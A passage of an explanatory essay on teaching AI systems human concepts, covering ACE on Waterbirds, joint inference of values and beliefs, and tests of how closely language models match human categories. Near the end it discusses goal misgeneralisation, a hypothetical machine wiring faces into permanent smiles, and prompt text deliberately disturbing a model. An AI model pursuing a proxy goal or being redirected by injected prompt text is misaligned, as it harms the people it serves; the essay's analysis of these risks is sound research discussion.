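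The researchers tried this on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the type of bird usually matches the background. One classifier should learn to recognise the bird and the other the background, although the labels describe only the bird. ACE's classifiers reached accuracies of 92.8% and 90.7%, compared with 84.7% and 63.1% for ordinary training. On the combination of bird and background where each method did worst, accuracy in recognising the bird was 70.9% with ACE and 51.1% with ordinary training.

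These scores depend on a lower limit, chosen by the engineer, on how often the two concepts disagree in the new images. A limit of 50% gave the best results. With a limit of 10%, accuracy on the hardest combination was 53.9%, hardly better than with ordinary training. But if the limit is higher than the true rate of disagreement, training forces the classifiers to disagree about ordinary cases. Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to estimate a suitable limit, but call it somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that classifiers can learn to disagree on the basis of irrelevant features. The number of ways to disagree grows quickly with the number of classifiers, from two with two classifiers to 1,022 (2¹⁰ − 2) with ten.

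ACE also favours boundaries that run through regions with few examples, on the assumption that the boundaries of human concepts do the same. This assumption fits the distinction between sedans and bicycles better than the one between cars and light vans, where many vehicles fall near the boundary, and there may be no gap around "consent". The method therefore depends partly on the shared concepts it was meant to do without. The developers also ran these tests themselves. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, helped fund the 2025 work, and the method has a patent pending.

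Even if a system finds the right candidates, somebody has to choose between them. In the video game, one look at two pictures was enough to decide. But a person shown two candidate definitions of harm would see only the examples the system picked, so Wentworth's ranking problem could recur. On questions such as life support, the person might not yet have a view for the system to discover.

### Should concepts come before values?

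Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone tries to make them share values. Young children often believe that a tall, thin glass contains more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. A child and an adult who both want to share the juice equally may therefore disagree about what is fair. Using the same words doesn't guarantee shared concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The speaker's behaviour would fit either "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part" as the meaning. Rane and colleagues recommend connecting words to sight and other senses, then refining their meaning through conversation, as people do.

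They give the crash in Tempe as an example, arguing that Uber's car lacked the concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk. That explains only part of the crash, since even with a better concept, the software would still have discarded the woman's earlier positions.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, makes the argument more exactly. In its example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise she can walk through, she will go to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows all the routes will conclude that she prefers fast food.

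The remedy is to infer her preferences and her picture of the world together:

*P*(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) = *P*(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) × *P*(*R*, *T̃*) / *P*(ζ).

Here *R* is what she values, *T̃* is what she believes about how the world works, and ζ is the path she takes. Suppose she may prefer the restaurant or the bakery and may or may not know about the building, with all four combinations equally likely at first. When she goes to the restaurant, the observer can rule out only the combination in which she prefers the bakery and knows how to reach it. If she goes to the bakery on another day, when it is open to the street, the only remaining combination is that she prefers the bakery and didn't know about the building.

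The researchers simulated this with paths through small grids. In the hardest case, the person preferred one goal but reached it on only one trip out of three, because the other two required shortcuts that the person hadn't noticed. A program that inferred only the person's values chose the wrong goal with confidence, while the joint program chose the right one. Of 100 people who saw the same paths, 70% answered this case correctly, and at least 98% answered each of the other three correctly. Their judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint program's and 0.757 with the other program's. With only four cases, that comparison is suggestive at best. The researchers had also told the joint program in advance which misunderstanding to look for.

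They also give an upper limit on how far the two programs' performance can differ. The limit is proportional to the largest possible reward, to the mismatch between the person's picture and the real world, and to γ / (1 − γ)², where γ measures how much later rewards count. This last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. A small misunderstanding could therefore make a much larger difference when a system plans far ahead, although the limit describes the worst case.

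This method infers concepts and values at the same time, although the paper's title suggests that concepts come first. This is probably the only option for value-laden categories. If the boundary of "harm" depends on Alice's values, nobody can finish teaching the concept before considering them. By contrast, an observer can find out whether she knows about an unlocked building without learning what she values.

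### How closely do current models match people?

Language models have changed this debate because they learn from an enormous amount of text in which people apply words such as "harm" to particular cases. Critics of "Magical Categories" point out that simple words now work quite well as instructions. A commenter on *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that a language model's training is largely practice in predicting what people mean and will say next, so we can refer to our concepts in ordinary language without finding them inside the network. This could work even for a confused concept such as "soul", because the model has learned how people use the word.

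Recent tests support some of this. People usually name things at a middle level of detail, such as "dog" rather than "poodle" or "animal". *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested two models that accept images and found the same tendency, which differed between living and non-living things as it does in people. When the prompt gave the models an expert role, their choice of level shifted in the same direction as human experts' does. Changing the role in a prompt can therefore alter which categories a system uses without retraining.

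*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used LLaMA3-70B's internal activity to predict how people judge similarity, sort things into categories and rate them on particular features. The ratings covered 52 category-feature pairs. The model's representations diverged from people's judgements on some features that depend on vision. This divergence could matter for deciding whether something looks like a car.

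The match also weakens when the differences between examples are small. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used examples that Italian speakers had given for various categories. It tested whether language models assigned a higher probability to a sentence of the form "X is a type of Y" when X was an example that came readily to mind for people than when it was one that rarely did. The best model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, was almost 20% more accurate when the two examples differed a lot in how readily they came to mind than when they differed little. Models also did worse on categories for which people had many examples. Newer models may well do better.

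A goal is more likely to fail on borderline members of a category than on typical ones. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg collected suitable data on borderline cases in 1978, when they asked people about 449 items in 18 categories. They recorded how typical each item was and how certain people were that it belonged. A dress is typical clothing, for example, and an adhesive bandage much less so. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) released these ratings in digital form as a benchmark for language models. A model that matches people should put a dress in the right category and also be uncertain about the same items as they are.

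*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) tested language models on value-laden terms by repeating a study of contracts with hidden fees. In the original study, researchers asked ordinary people and legal professionals from elite law schools the same questions. Ordinary people thought the fees were unfair and were lukewarm about whether the customer had really consented, but still expected courts to enforce the contract. All eight language models, answering in the role of a person, reproduced this pattern, and most came closer to the ordinary people than to the professionals.

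This result supports the optimists, since "consent" is the kind of category that seemed hardest to learn from examples. But reproducing the order of three judgements is easier than drawing the same boundary in each new case. The study also had two human standards, the public's and the lawyers'. A developer who wants a system to respect consent has to decide which to follow, and can't settle that by measuring the system's similarity to human judgement.

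Models might also have seen the test cases during training. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) raises this concern about cases in which a rule's wording and purpose conflict. In one, a household bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, and a barefoot visitor with filthy feet does the reverse. A model that has read about an experiment can repeat people's answers without being able to use the concept elsewhere, so new cases are a better test.

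### Recognising harm and avoiding it

A system can classify cases of harm correctly and still act on something else. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases in which a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal doesn't. The standard agent in the video game still avoided monsters after the coin had moved, but no longer pursued the coin. A test of whether the agent could tell coins from walls might not have revealed the problem.

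Yudkowsky's defenders say he always expected advanced systems to understand human values, and that the difficulty is making them act on those values. "Magical Categories" only partly supports this. It describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which language models have made look easier than it did in 2008. But it also argues that a perfect concept of a smile would not have saved Hibbard's proposal. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was powerful enough, it could wire their faces into permanent smiles, which would still fit the concept.

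Engineers can try to make a language model act on a concept through its prompt, for example by instructing it to avoid harm. This takes little effort and often works, but the commenter who recommends natural language also warns that other text in the prompt can disturb the model's behaviour, accidentally or deliberately. A few sentences could stop the model from acting on the concept, even though it would still have that concept.

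A more direct approach would be to find the concept and the process that searches for plans inside the network, then rewire that process to aim at the concept. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that this is unlikely to be straightforward. Researchers would need reliable tools for identifying the concept, and the network may not have one general search process, since shortcuts specialised for particular goals are often more efficient. The concept may also be too vague to remain a safe target as the system learns more. The essay favours making the intended goal part of the reward throughout training, so that the system's concept of it becomes more precise as its abilities grow. Engineers would reward the tow truck from the beginning for keeping the bay open to ambulances, and would count vans, wrecks and rubbish skips as obstructions. They would still need a good description of what they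 wanted, because a poor one would shape both the concept and the behaviour.
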